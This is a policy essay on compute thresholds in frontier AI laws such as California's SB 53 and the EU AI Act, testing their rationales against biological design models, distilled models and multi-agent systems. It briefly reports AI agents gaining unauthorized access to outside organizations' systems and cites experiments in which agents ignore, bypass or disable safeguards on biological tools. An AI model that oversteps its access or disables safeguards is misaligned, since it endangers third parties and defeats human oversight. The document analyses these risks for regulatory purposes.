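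The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. If those models were among those trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, even a law requiring reports of every loss of control by a frontier model would not cover these incidents.

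On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion under other laws, alleging a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to impose civil penalties and make OpenAI change its practices (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). That law applies to businesses generally, so Bonta does not need to prove how much compute the models took. But a lawsuit four months later is a poor substitute for a prompt report. The state can sue only over incidents it knows about, and in this case Hugging Face and OpenAI had both made the intrusion public.

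### California's 2026 review

SB 53's annual review addresses which models count as frontier models, a question that wider incident reporting would not settle. The review's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

The first review was badly timed for public comment. The California Department of Technology announced that it would consider only comments submitted through its form before June 1, 2026. Anthropic began recommending a 10^25 threshold in June, the Hugging Face intrusion came in July, and McCandlish's disclosure came in December. People who commented on time could not have discussed the intrusion or the disclosure. The department can still consider all three, since the statute tells it to assess "recent evidence and developments".

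The department's job is to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and it would have to decide what that phrase means before it could recommend a threshold. If the phrase means the most capable models, McCandlish's disclosure is strong evidence that the definition now fails. If it means the largest training runs, the definition still covers them, along with a growing number of models trained with less compute.

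California's Department of Technology must align its recommendation with any definition that Congress adopts, to the extent consistent with SB 53's purposes. If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, officials could only raise its threshold, which would push California away from the lower threshold that Anthropic wants.

The November recommendations did not settle the scope of the law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies" must follow. Wiblin describes the same standards as binding on every large frontier AI company, a far smaller group. The governor's announcement does not mention the 10^26 threshold or propose another. The bill's drafters will have to decide whether the new duties use SB 53's definitions. If the bill required a shutdown plan or an independent evaluation only for "frontier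 models", it would have the same gap as the present law.

If California passes a law in 2027 to change the definition, it would by default take effect in January 2028, according to Wiblin. The legislature could act faster through an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds majority, or in a special session. On the ordinary schedule, the number of models above 10^26 would grow from 24 to 47 before the new definition applied, by Kumar and Manning's median estimates. SB 1047 would have allowed quicker changes by letting officials update some definitions through regulation. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have done the same, according to a California Assembly analysis.

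### How a frontier-relative threshold would work

A frontier-relative threshold would adjust without a new statute each time. The rule is:

T = f × L

Here T is the threshold, L is the training compute of the largest run so far, and f is a fraction that the legislature chooses. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing L for three months at a time, so that developers know the threshold in advance.

Suppose the largest run on January 1 is 6 × 10^26 FLOP and f is one tenth. The threshold is then 6 × 10^25 FLOP until the end of March. In February a company finishes a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so on April 1 the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A model trained by another company with 10^26 FLOP is covered if it is finished in March but not if it is finished in April, even though it is equally capable in either month.

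If a law set its threshold at a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run, that fraction would determine how many models the law covers. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for 2025 to 2028 are 6 to 8 new models a year if the fraction is about a third, 14 to 16 if it is a tenth, and 20 to 24 if it is about a thirtieth. The law would also have to specify whether the duties for a covered model continue once the threshold rises above it. If they lapsed, the law would cover only recent models. If they continued, at 15 new models a year the law would cover about 60 after four years, not far below the forecast for the fixed 10^26 threshold in 2028.

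A regulator would also need to know L, and the public estimates are poor. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, tracks the largest known run using Epoch AI's data and warns that recent figures are uncertain and open to revision. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of around 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, but Kumar and Manning forecast no more than a 5% chance that any model would pass 10^27 by the end of that year. If the largest run were actually 8 × 10^26 and a regulator relied on 4 × 10^27, a one-tenth threshold would be 4 × 10^26 instead of 8 × 10^25, and would not cover the models in between. The regulator would need confidential figures from the developers. The November recommendations would require companies to report every quarter how they allocate their computing power, so California could ask for the size of their largest runs at the same time.

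Even with better data, a frontier-relative threshold can miss efficient frontier models like those McCandlish described, because it still ranks models by compute and rises with the largest training run. In the earlier example, one of the world's best models, if it took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, would be covered in March, when the threshold was 6 × 10^25. A similar model finished in April would fall far below the new threshold of 3 × 10^26. To keep covering such models, the legislature would have to set f at about 1/38, because the largest run would be nearly 38 times their size. That might be manageable. On Kumar and Manning's medians, the threshold would cover somewhat more than 20 to 24 new models a year, instead of about 15. The real number would probably be higher, since their database is less complete for models further from the frontier.

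## Testing the principles on other systems

A reason for covering frontier models is also a reason for covering anything else it fits. If a legislature regulates large models because they take a great deal of computation, either it should regulate other things that take as much, or computation was not its whole reason. A *generalization test* checks a principle in this way. It has four steps:

1. Write the principle in general form, without mentioning frontier models.
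2. List other systems that fit it.
3. Decide whether the law should cover those systems for the same reason.
4. If it should, accept the wider coverage. If it should not, add the missing qualification to the principle or give the principle up.

Published authors have run some of the tests below, and the text names them. The others are new.

### Philosophical background and limits

The first step draws on what philosophers call universalizability. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare argued that anyone who judges an act wrong must judge every relevantly similar act wrong too. In his example, a creditor wants to have a debtor jailed but also owes money to someone else. If the creditor thinks unpaid lenders ought to jail their debtors, the creditor must accept being jailed too. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), Frederick Schauer made a similar point about law, that a judge who gives a reason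 for a decision is committed to more than that decision.

Testing principles against awkward cases is an old method. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers the view that justice means telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. Suppose a man lends a friend a weapon, goes mad, and asks for it back. Returning it would not be just, so the view is wrong as stated. But the case does not refute the rule "return what you borrow unless the owner would do harm with it". A counterexample can show that a principle needs a qualification without showing that it is worthless.

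The fourth step allows revision of either the principles or the judgments about cases. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state people reach by adjusting both until they fit. The European Commission did something like this in 2025 while choosing a compute figure for general-purpose models. Its draft relied partly on examples of models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission then decided that these examples were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained the models purely for research, and it changed the figure.

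The test can mislead if whoever runs it overlooks a relevant difference. Shelly Kagan warned in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that a feature can matter in one setting and not in another. Training compute could be useless for judging weather programs and still be informative about language models. The judgment about the comparison case may also be wrong. Peter Singer objected to Rawls's method in 1974, arguing that some firm moral judgments are left over from discarded religious systems. In technology law, a mistaken judgment is more likely to come from habit, because people assume that a kind of software shouldn't be regulated if nobody regulates it now.

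### More computation, more danger

Stated generally, the principle is that the more computation something takes, the more dangerous it is. This would make large scientific simulations dangerous. An exascale supercomputer performs 10^18 operations per second, so a climate simulation using the whole machine would pass the EU figure of 10^25 in 116 days and the American figure of 10^26 in a little over three years, but nobody thinks its operators would then need a plan to prevent bioterrorism. A simulation of a nuclear warhead might take just as many operations, and governments do guard such simulations, but they do so because of what the program and its data are about.

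If the principle concerns only training compute, it doesn't apply to conventional simulations, which involve no training, but it still applies to AI weather models. Yet the European Commission's guidelines exclude a model trained only on weather patterns or physical systems, even at 10^24 FLOP, because it is too narrow. They also exclude models trained with that much compute only to play chess, sharpen images or generate music.

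Heim and Koessler would agree, because they claim a correlation between compute and risk only for general-purpose models. The principle without that restriction therefore misstates their claim, but testing it still shows how much their argument depends on the term "general-purpose". The term excludes the simulations, chess programs and image sharpeners regardless of how much compute they use. Generality also explains much of the link to danger, since a model that learns from text on every subject will probably pick up some virology, while a larger weather model only gets better at predicting weather. Compute plays a smaller role, which is to rank the models that remain.

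Even in general-purpose models, some training compute adds little danger. Cohere, which builds multilingual models, points out that a model needs more training compute for each language it covers. Suppose training one model in English takes 8 × 10^25 operations, and training another to the same standard in English and 40 other languages takes 1.2 × 10^26. Only the second passes the 10^26 threshold, although it contains no more information about pathogens. It could help people who don't read English, which adds some risk, but hardly enough to explain why the law covers only that model.

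Cohere also compares judging AI by compute to judging electricity by wattage, since the danger of a given wattage depends on whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a dangling live wire. The comparison works against a law that uses compute alone to decide how a model is treated, but it is weaker against one that uses compute as a first filter, because electrical codes set stricter rules for high-voltage equipment wherever it is.

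Cohere's example of a *good* threshold, low birth weight, has a similar problem. Cohere considers its relationship with harm clear and direct, but many babies below the usual line of 2,500 grams are healthy. Doctors mainly use the line to decide which babies to watch more closely, which is how Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to be used. The important difference is that doctors can check their line against the records of millions of births, and nobody has comparable records for AI models.

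### Unpredictable abilities

Defenders also argue that the largest training runs deserve attention because nobody can forecast what the resulting models will do. If the same principle applies regardless of size, regulators should examine any system whose abilities its maker cannot forecast, including a model of modest scale trained with a new method. Suppose a laboratory finds a way for a model to keep learning from its own mistakes, and tries it first on a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. Nobody has experience with such a model, so regulators have the same reason to examine it as they have to examine a record-breaking run that uses standard methods.

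Large advances of this sort have happened before. Cohere cites convolutional neural networks, which transformed image recognition in 2012, and the transformer, which followed in 2017. Both came from changes in model structure, not simply from more compute.

Heim and Koessler still prefer compute, for two reasons. They say that, on the evidence available in 2024, a model's design and training method affected its capabilities much less than compute did. They also say that methods are hard to measure because they vary in many ways that interact. For example, a certain number of layers may suit one training setup but not another. This is a good argument against writing "new training method" into a statute, since many papers in the field claim to have one.

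Their first reason has held up less well. They expected only limited gains from improvements after pre-training, and thought it unlikely that a model could skip several generations of growth in compute. The estimate that early reasoning training was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute is consistent with that prediction, but tenfold is also the full difference between the EU and American thresholds.

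The principle also covers systems that it should not. The largest chess program ever trained might play in ways its developers did not foresee, but nobody expects it to learn how to make toxins. Unfamiliarity gives a safety regulator reason to examine a system only if the system's unforeseen abilities could plausibly be dangerous, and the main sign of that is a broad range of abilities. With this qualification, the principle supports examining the modest model with the new training method. A defender of the present thresholds should accept that result and explain that the thresholds omit such models because the models are difficult to define.

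### Mass harm and biological models

Suppose instead that the law should cover whatever could help someone cause mass deaths. Governor Newsom's remark that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones is an informal test of this principle. Biological design models are the obvious example. They learn from gene or protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and can then propose new sequences.

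ESM3 is a protein model from EvolutionaryScale. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, it fills in the rest. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), the paper that introduced ESM3, reports that the largest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. EvolutionaryScale gives the same figure, rounded, on its website.

Evo 2 works with whole genomes and can process a stretch of DNA a million nucleotides (letters) long. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* reports that it has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides. Its predecessor, Evo 1, had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion nucleotides, according to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*. If each nucleotide counts as one token, 6 × N × D gives a rough estimate of the training compute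 for both models.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the old biology line of 10^23 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | About 2.2 × 10^24 (estimate) | 22 times | About 2% |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 (published) | 11 times | About 1% |
| Evo 1 | 7 billion | About 1.3 × 10^22 (estimate) | About an eighth | About 0.01% |
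| ESM3, smallest version | 1.4 billion | About 6.5 × 10^21 (estimate, one pass through the data) | About a fifteenth | Less than 0.01% |

The smallest version of ESM3 matters because anyone can download it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) attributes the compute figure of 1.07 × 10^24 to this version, almost certainly by mistake. A model with 1.4 billion parameters would have to process 127 trillion tokens to use that much compute, or about 165 passes through ESM3's 771 billion unique tokens. The largest version would need fewer than three passes. The downloadable version would have needed about 15 passes to reach the 10^23 threshold in President Biden's executive order, so it probably fell below it.

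The old threshold would therefore have covered the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 but missed models that can already do useful design work. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* introduces Evo 1.5, which had 50% more pre-training than one version of Evo 1, for a total of about 1.9 × 10^22 operations, a fifth of the old threshold. Researchers used the Evo 1 family to design new genes that worked. A working gene is far simpler than a pathogen, but these results show that biological design does not require 10^23 operations.

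Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether these models are dangerous. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, from the research organization RAND, describes an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, some of them because they could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. They rated another 15 "Amber", meaning the tools needed closer case-by-case review. About half the tools received neither rating.

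Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that they did not test them in practice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026, sorts tools into tiers based on their capability, who can access them and how bad the consequences could be. It puts protein design in a "moderate" tier and treats it as a leading concern when the user can also have the designs synthesized.

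Other reviews found less cause for concern. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk, and that much of the research claiming otherwise was speculative. Its lead author, Aidan Peppin, worked on policy at Cohere's research arm. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, found that biological models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. Both reviews came out before AI agents became good at operating biological tools.

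The two groups may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each of seven steps, which gives about a 0.02% chance of completing them all. If a model raised the chance to 45% on four of the steps, the overall chance would rise fivefold, to about 0.11%. A reviewer could fairly call the immediate risk low because the attacker would still almost certainly fail, but a government facing many would-be attackers could just as fairly object to the fivefold increase. On present evidence, the principle supports covering the most worrying tools but not the whole class.

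EU law probably covers none of them as models with systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues applied the AI Act to ESM3 and found that the model does not qualify as general-purpose, because the Commission, in its guidelines, expects a general-purpose model to generate human language, or images or video from text. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, even though the Act lists biological sequences among the types of input and output it should consider when designating one. The same requirement excludes weather models, but the principle of preventing mass harm gives a much better reason to cover biological models.

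Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could count a model as general-purpose if it performs many different tasks within one field. That would cover ESM3, but it would also cover a physics model that handled many different physics problems. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, which fits the principle better but would take much longer.

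A lower compute threshold for biology is a less promising fix. Heim and Koessler have doubts about one, partly because data quality matters more for specialized biological tools. The ESM3 paper offers some evidence the other way, since larger versions of the model did better on the hardest design problems. But as Cohere noted, a developer could also have avoided the 2023 order's lower threshold by mixing in other data, because it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations on 45% biological sequences and 55% ordinary text would have escaped it, even though its training used more compute on biology than ESM3's did.

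Lowering the general threshold until it reached every harmful model would be worse. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares harmful campaigns with ordinary academic and commercial workloads, and finds that every ordinary workload in its comparison used more compute than any of the campaigns. A single biomedical experiment used as much compute as generating hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

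The alternative is to identify dangerous tools individually, which doesn't require a compute figure. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes an option for a government to identify the riskiest biological tools, require an assessment of each, and allow only qualified researchers unrestricted access. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND now recommends protecting particular biological tools and datasets.

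### Cost and convenience

The argument that a compute threshold spares small developers implies that a law may impose duties on those who can afford them. A film studio that spends $70 million on computing to render an animated film could pay for a safety report as easily as a laboratory that spends $70 million on a training run. But the studio should not have to write a plan for preventing an AI catastrophe, because ability to pay is not evidence of danger. The principle is still useful as a limit. Once there is another reason to think a group of models may be dangerous, lawmakers can consider cost when deciding how much to require of each developer.

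Size is a better reason for regulation when it measures possible harm. EU privacy law, for example, requires organizations to assess risks when they process personal data on a large scale. According to Heim and Koessler, most member states define "large scale" by the number of people whose data is involved, and these are the people a leak would hurt. A training budget is not directly connected to the number of people a model could harm.

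The ability to measure something early is no better as a reason to regulate it. Electricity use has nearly all the practical advantages of training compute. A factory can forecast it before production starts, an outside company meters it, and cutting it usually means producing less. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and draws a kilowatt, including cooling, a training run of 10^26 operations uses about 70 gigawatt-hours. An aluminum smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year, at around 14 megawatt-hours a tonne, uses that much in less than four days, but nobody would put it under a frontier AI law.

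Parameter count is a harder comparison because it has some connection with capability. Developers can also count parameters easily before training, so early measurement cannot be what makes training compute the better choice. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that President Biden's order used parameter count too, describing dual-use foundation models as having at least tens of billions of parameters.

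Heim and Koessler argue that compute tracks capability better than parameter count does. A mixture-of-experts design can multiply a model's parameters without making it much more capable, and a developer can remove parameters after training with little loss of ability. Convenience matters only in choosing between measures that track capability well enough.

### A distilled copy of a covered model

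Distillation is a harder case because the comparison system is also an AI model. Suppose a company has a parent model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and covered by every current frontier AI law. The company uses it to write 10 trillion tokens of text, then trains a student with 100 billion parameters on that text. Suppose also that the student is as capable as the parent. The student's own training run took 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the EU and American thresholds.

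Cohere warned in 2024 that it was unclear how a count of training operations would deal with distillation, in which a student model learns from a parent model's output. The EU partly resolves this by counting the operations used to generate synthetic training data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the count includes generating data the developer later discards, but excludes generating publicly available synthetic data. If the parent model uses 500 billion parameters for each token, writing the text takes another 10^25 operations. This brings the company's total to 1.6 × 10^25, so the EU presumes that the student model has systemic risk.

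Now suppose the company publishes the text and a rival trains an identical student on it. The rival's total compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption does not apply. The two students have the same parameters and abilities. They differ only in who generated the text, and no principle about danger justifies treating them differently for that reason.

If the law covers the parent because of what it can do, it should cover both students. A student may even be more dangerous than the parent, since it is cheaper to run, easier to copy, and may not have inherited all of the parent's safety training. The principle about unpredictable abilities gives a weaker reason to cover the students, because regulators who have tested the parent already have a fair idea of what the students can do. They could reasonably ask for only a shorter set of tests.

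A clause on equal performance seems the natural way to cover distilled models, provided it is worded carefully. The clause in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 relied on the performance that "could reasonably be expected" from the amount of compute. The rival could argue that nobody would expect such high performance from 6 × 10^24 operations, and that its student model did well because of the parent model's text. A clause meant to cover distilled models should be based on how well the model performs, regardless of the compute and data used to train it.

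### Many copies working together

Copying a trained model does not add to its training compute. A company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and run 1,000 copies that divide up a task, check each other's work and share what they find. The group might be able to carry out a cyberattack that one copy could not, but the total counted under the law would still be 5 × 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised a similar case when they argued for regulating companies instead of models.

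Multiplying the training compute by the number of copies would give 5 × 10^28, but this would be absurd because whether the same group met the threshold could change each time someone started another copy. Cohere describes a related problem with systems in which one model's output becomes another's input. Adding up the compute of all the models may exaggerate the risk, while counting each separately may miss what they can do together.

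Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) deals with a more worrying combination, in which a general-purpose agent operates specialized biological models. The agent can choose a tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its results, so a user needs less expertise. The pair may have dangerous abilities that neither shows when tested alone. Suppose training the agent's model took 8 × 10^25 operations and training the biological tool took as many as Evo 2. Their total would be about 8.2 × 10^25, so the pair would fall below the American threshold whether their operations were counted separately or together.

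Regulators also cannot rely on safeguards inside the biological tools. The Forum cites recent experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable these safeguards. It concludes that model developers, toolmakers and whoever runs the system must all contribute to safety. As an industry body, the Forum has an interest in spreading responsibility, but its technical point about the safeguards holds regardless.

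The principle still needs a limit, because 500 copies of a model answering refund requests are also a group working together. The limit should depend on whether the group can do something dangerous. American rules on the most dangerous pathogens require laboratories to register and the people who work there to be vetted, because the equipment, materials and staff are more dangerous together than apart. The equivalent for AI would be to test models in the combinations people will use, and the Forum recommends testing agents and biological tools together. However, a customer may assemble the group long after the developer has finished testing.

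The table sets out the verdicts and marks which tests have a published source.

| Principle | Comparison system | Should a frontier AI law cover it for this reason? | Repair | Source of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computation means more danger | Climate simulation; AI weather model | No | Limit the principle to general-purpose models | Simulation: new. Weather model: European Commission |
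| More computation means more danger, among general-purpose models | Model that covers 40 more languages | Only weakly | Rely on compute only where differences are large | New, from a point by Cohere |
| Nobody can forecast its abilities | Modest model with a new training method | Yes | Drop the reference to scale; require broad abilities | New |
| It could help cause mass deaths | Biological design models | Yes, for the riskiest tools | Judge each tool by capability and access; drop the general-purpose requirement | ESM3 under EU law: Qureshi and colleagues. Comparison with the old 10^23 line: new |
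| The developer can afford the duties | Film studio | No | Use cost only to limit the burden | New |
| Developers can measure it early | Aluminum smelter; parameter count | No | Use convenience only to choose between measures that track danger | Smelter: new. Parameter count: Heim and Koessler |
| It is as capable as a covered model | Distilled student | Yes | Test performance directly, whatever the compute | New, from a problem raised by Cohere |
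| It could help cause mass deaths | Many copies, or an agent with biological tools | Yes, if the group has a dangerous ability | Test models in the combinations people will run | Copies: Ball and Ramakrishnan. Agent with tools: Frontier Model Forum |

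## Whether a flawed principle should change which systems are covered

Several of the usual reasons for regulating frontier models give the wrong answer when applied to other systems. The law may still cover the right models, because people often reach a sensible rule by a bad argument. In the 1840s, London's sanitary reformers wanted to clear filth from streets and houses because they believed foul air caused disease. The air wasn't the cause, but the filth did carry cholera, so it still made sense to remove it. A legislature that finds a flaw in its reasons has to work out whether the flaw affects what its law should cover.

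### Three defects and how to tell them apart

The principle "the more computation something takes, the more dangerous it is" is false as a general claim, since a climate simulation can take as many operations as a frontier model without endangering anyone. A legislature that had relied on this principle would need another reason for its law. If it found one that supported covering the same models, it could keep the wording. Otherwise it should repeal the rule or choose a different criterion. Changing the threshold would not help, because no number of operations separates dangerous simulations from harmless ones.

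A principle can also be true but apply to more systems than the law covers. Regulators have reason to examine models that could help someone cause mass deaths, but the same reason applies to some biological design models that take a hundredth as much compute. The legislature should either extend the law to those models or explain why it treats them differently, for instance because another law already covers them. It has no reason to give up the principle or exempt the general-purpose models.

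Finally, the principle may be sound but the number out of date. Suppose a legislature wanted to cover models with the abilities it expected from 10^26 operations of training, and developers can now produce those abilities with 2 × 10^25. The reason for the law and the usefulness of ranking models by compute have not changed, so the legislature only needs to lower the threshold.

All three defects can leave a dangerous model outside the law, so they are easy to confuse. It helps to check whether any compute threshold would separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones. Suppose regulators test 30 models trained with between 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. If nearly all the dangerous ones used more than 4 × 10^25 and nearly all the harmless ones used less, 4 × 10^25 is the right threshold. If the dangerous models are scattered across the whole range, a threshold low enough to include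 them will include almost everything else too. In that case, the principle that more compute means more danger is no longer accurate enough to use, even for general-purpose models.

Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 Claude models could mean either that the threshold is too high or that compute is becoming a poor guide to capability. If most of the models used slightly less than 10^26 FLOP, a lower threshold would cover them and few others. If some used far less and still matched the world's best models, the problem is using compute as the measure. Anthropic did not publish the total compute for each model, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

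### The case for leaving coverage alone

The simplest defense of an existing rule is that another principle supports the same coverage. If compute turned out to be a poor predictor of danger, California might still want to collect information from the developers with the largest training runs, largely the same companies, because they know the most about where the technology is going. But the new principle has to justify the rule's actual boundary, including the compute threshold. A law meant to gather evidence from the leading developers has little reason to cover a university that first reaches 10^26 operations in 2032, when the leaders may be using a thousand times as much compute.

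Legal philosophers have a more general reason to tolerate rules that fit badly. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) summarizes the theory from his book *Playing by the Rules* that a rule is a generalization people follow even when the reasons behind it don't apply. A minimum driving age of 16, for example, rests on the idea that only responsible people should drive, but it keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. If police officers ignored the age limit whenever they met a mature 15-year-old, it would only be a rule of thumb. DeCew, reviewing the book, explains that Schauer does not regard such rules as defective, and that a bad fit only raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

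Following a rule can be sensible even in cases where it gives the wrong answer, because people who decide case by case make mistakes too. Schauer compares a procedure that would make six mistakes in a thousand decisions with one that would make ten. The first is better, even if all six of its mistakes are obvious. If California let officials exempt any model above 10^26 operations that they considered harmless, the officials would correct some errors. But they would also depend heavily on tests by developers who wanted the exemption, and would probably exempt some dangerous models.

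However, this argument constrains the people who apply a rule much more than the people who make it. One of Schauer's examples is a police officer who believes that an illegal wiretap would do more good than harm. The officer may be right, but the power to revise the rule belongs to legislatures, whose work Schauer describes as mostly a matter of judgment and policy. His argument is therefore a good reason for OpenAI's lawyers and California's emergency officials to apply the 10^26 threshold as written, but very little reason for the legislature to keep it. The only caution is that developers plan large training runs well in advance, so a threshold that changed every few months would lose much of its value as a rule.

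Schauer also discusses whether officials should have more freedom to narrow a rule than to widen it. A restaurant with a "no dogs allowed" sign can easily admit a well-behaved guide dog. Reading the sign to exclude bears and pigs seems to claim more authority, although both readings serve the sign's purpose. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can narrow the rule by accepting a developer's rebuttal and widen it by designating a model below the threshold. California's officials can do neither. Schauer warns that the preference for narrowing assumes that wrongful official action is worse than wrongful inaction. That assumption is reasonable for parking fines but not for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

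Another defense is that rules cost less to use than standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. A rule, such as "more than 10^26 operations", is settled before anyone acts, while much of the content of a standard, such as "capable enough to pose a serious risk", is decided afterward, when an official or court applies it. A rule usually costs more to write because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, but then companies don't each have to guess what a court will decide, and courts don't each have to work it out.

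The balance depends partly on how often the law will be applied. Millions of drivers rely on speed limits every day, so it is worth studying a road once and posting a number. Frontier AI laws apply to far fewer cases. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, and a competent agency could judge that many individually. But hundreds of developers need to know that the law does not apply to them, and a vague standard would lead many of them to consult lawyers.

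The 10^26 figure took unusually little work for a rule, since the 2023 executive order gave no calculation for it. Its drafters left much of the work of finding the right answer to later legislatures, most of which copied the number. This weakens the claim that a rule deserves respect for the thought behind it. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complicated laws. A legislature that lost confidence in compute could write a more detailed rule, such as a list of benchmark scores fixed in advance, instead of a standard.

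American constitutional law gives legislatures plenty of room to leave coverage incomplete. In the leading case, *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co* (1955), an Oklahoma law barred opticians from fitting lenses, or even putting a customer's old lenses into new frames, without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist, but exempted shops that sold ready-made glasses. A lower federal court thought this unequal treatment was unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that reform "may take one step at a time" and that a legislature may begin with the part of a problem it considers most acute. The Court reasoned that ready-made glasses might have been a small business in Oklahoma or might have raised different problems.

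A developer would therefore probably lose an equal protection case if it complained that SB 53 covered its model but not a rival's equally dangerous one. But the decision is only about when courts should strike down a law, so it gives legislators no reason to keep a bad definition. The Supreme Court accepted that Oklahoma's law might be "needless" and "wasteful" in many cases, and said that a law need not be fully consistent with its aims to be constitutional. It told people who objected to take their complaint to the voters.

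California has a better claim than most to be regulating one step at a time, because its legislature anticipated "additional legislation" on models from smaller or trailing developers in the findings of the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). This is good evidence that the omission of those models was not an oversight. But the legislature also admitted, in effect, that the reason for the law extends beyond its present scope, so the finding supports the 10^26 threshold only until those models become dangerous.

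California may have trouble recognizing when that happens. Developers need not report incidents involving models below the threshold, so the state could lack the evidence it needs for the second step. The yearly review of definitions may not help either. The finding describes a dangerous model well behind the leaders, but such a model would not be a reason to change the definition of "frontier model".

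### The case for changing coverage

The oldest argument for change is that the law should treat like cases alike. If two companies release equally dangerous models, and only one has to test its model and publish the results, the other gains a commercial advantage for no good reason. The people at risk have a stronger complaint, because the unregulated model can be used to harm them just as badly even if it took only 9 × 10^25 operations to train.

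A legislature can treat like cases alike by exempting everyone instead of extending the law, and in Oklahoma that might have been the better choice. The argument favors wider coverage only if the duties are worth having. It also allows different treatment where there is a relevant difference, which may be practical. For example, a legislature can leave out models trained with new methods because nobody can define them clearly. It has no such excuse for treating two otherwise identical distilled models differently because different companies generated their training text.

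A gap can also give false assurance, as Governor Newsom warned when he vetoed SB 1047. The harm depends on whether anyone relies on the category. A hospital might choose a model partly because it is not a "frontier model", assuming that the state therefore considers it safe. An insurer might charge less to cover it. California could prevent much of this by stating that falling below the threshold is not evidence of safety. That would be easy, but it would not help if the state's own officials stopped watching smaller models.

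A wrong principle also leads to mistakes in later decisions, even if today's coverage happens to be right. London's reformers were right to remove the contents of cesspools, but because they blamed smells for disease, their theory gave them no reason to keep the waste out of the Thames, where many Londoners got their drinking water. They had it flushed into the river, which helped to spread cholera.

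The FRONTIER Act may contain a similar mistake, since officials could raise its compute threshold but never lower it. Legislators can justify a threshold of 10^26 today whether they want to follow the largest training runs or cover dangerous abilities. A legislator who looked only at current coverage would not notice that the second purpose needs a threshold that officials can lower.

Judges face the same difficulty when the wording is unclear. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate practice text that it then throws away. SB 53 does not specify whether the operations used to generate the discarded text count. A court has a reason to count them if the law is about who invests most heavily in AI, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would then make the model a frontier model. But if the law is about what the model can do, those operations are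 irrelevant because the text never reached the model. To choose sensibly, the court needs to know which principle the legislature had in mind.

### What it costs to cover more

Even a legislature that accepts the case for change has to decide how far to go, because a wider scope usually covers more harmless models. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 models in the world are dangerous. A high compute threshold covers 20 models, 6 of them dangerous, while a lower threshold covers 60, 9 of them dangerous.

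An opponent of the lower threshold would point out that the share of covered models that are dangerous falls from 30% to 15%. But the share alone cannot settle the question. Let *H* be the harm that the law prevents, on average, for each dangerous model it covers, and let *c* be the cost of covering one model. The net benefit of each threshold is:

High threshold: 6H − 20c

Low threshold: 9H − 60c

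The lower threshold covers 40 more models to reach 3 more dangerous ones. The lower threshold is better if 3H is greater than 40c, or H is more than about 13 times c. If H is between about 3 and 13 times c, the high threshold is better. If H is less than about 3 times c, the law is not worth having at either threshold.

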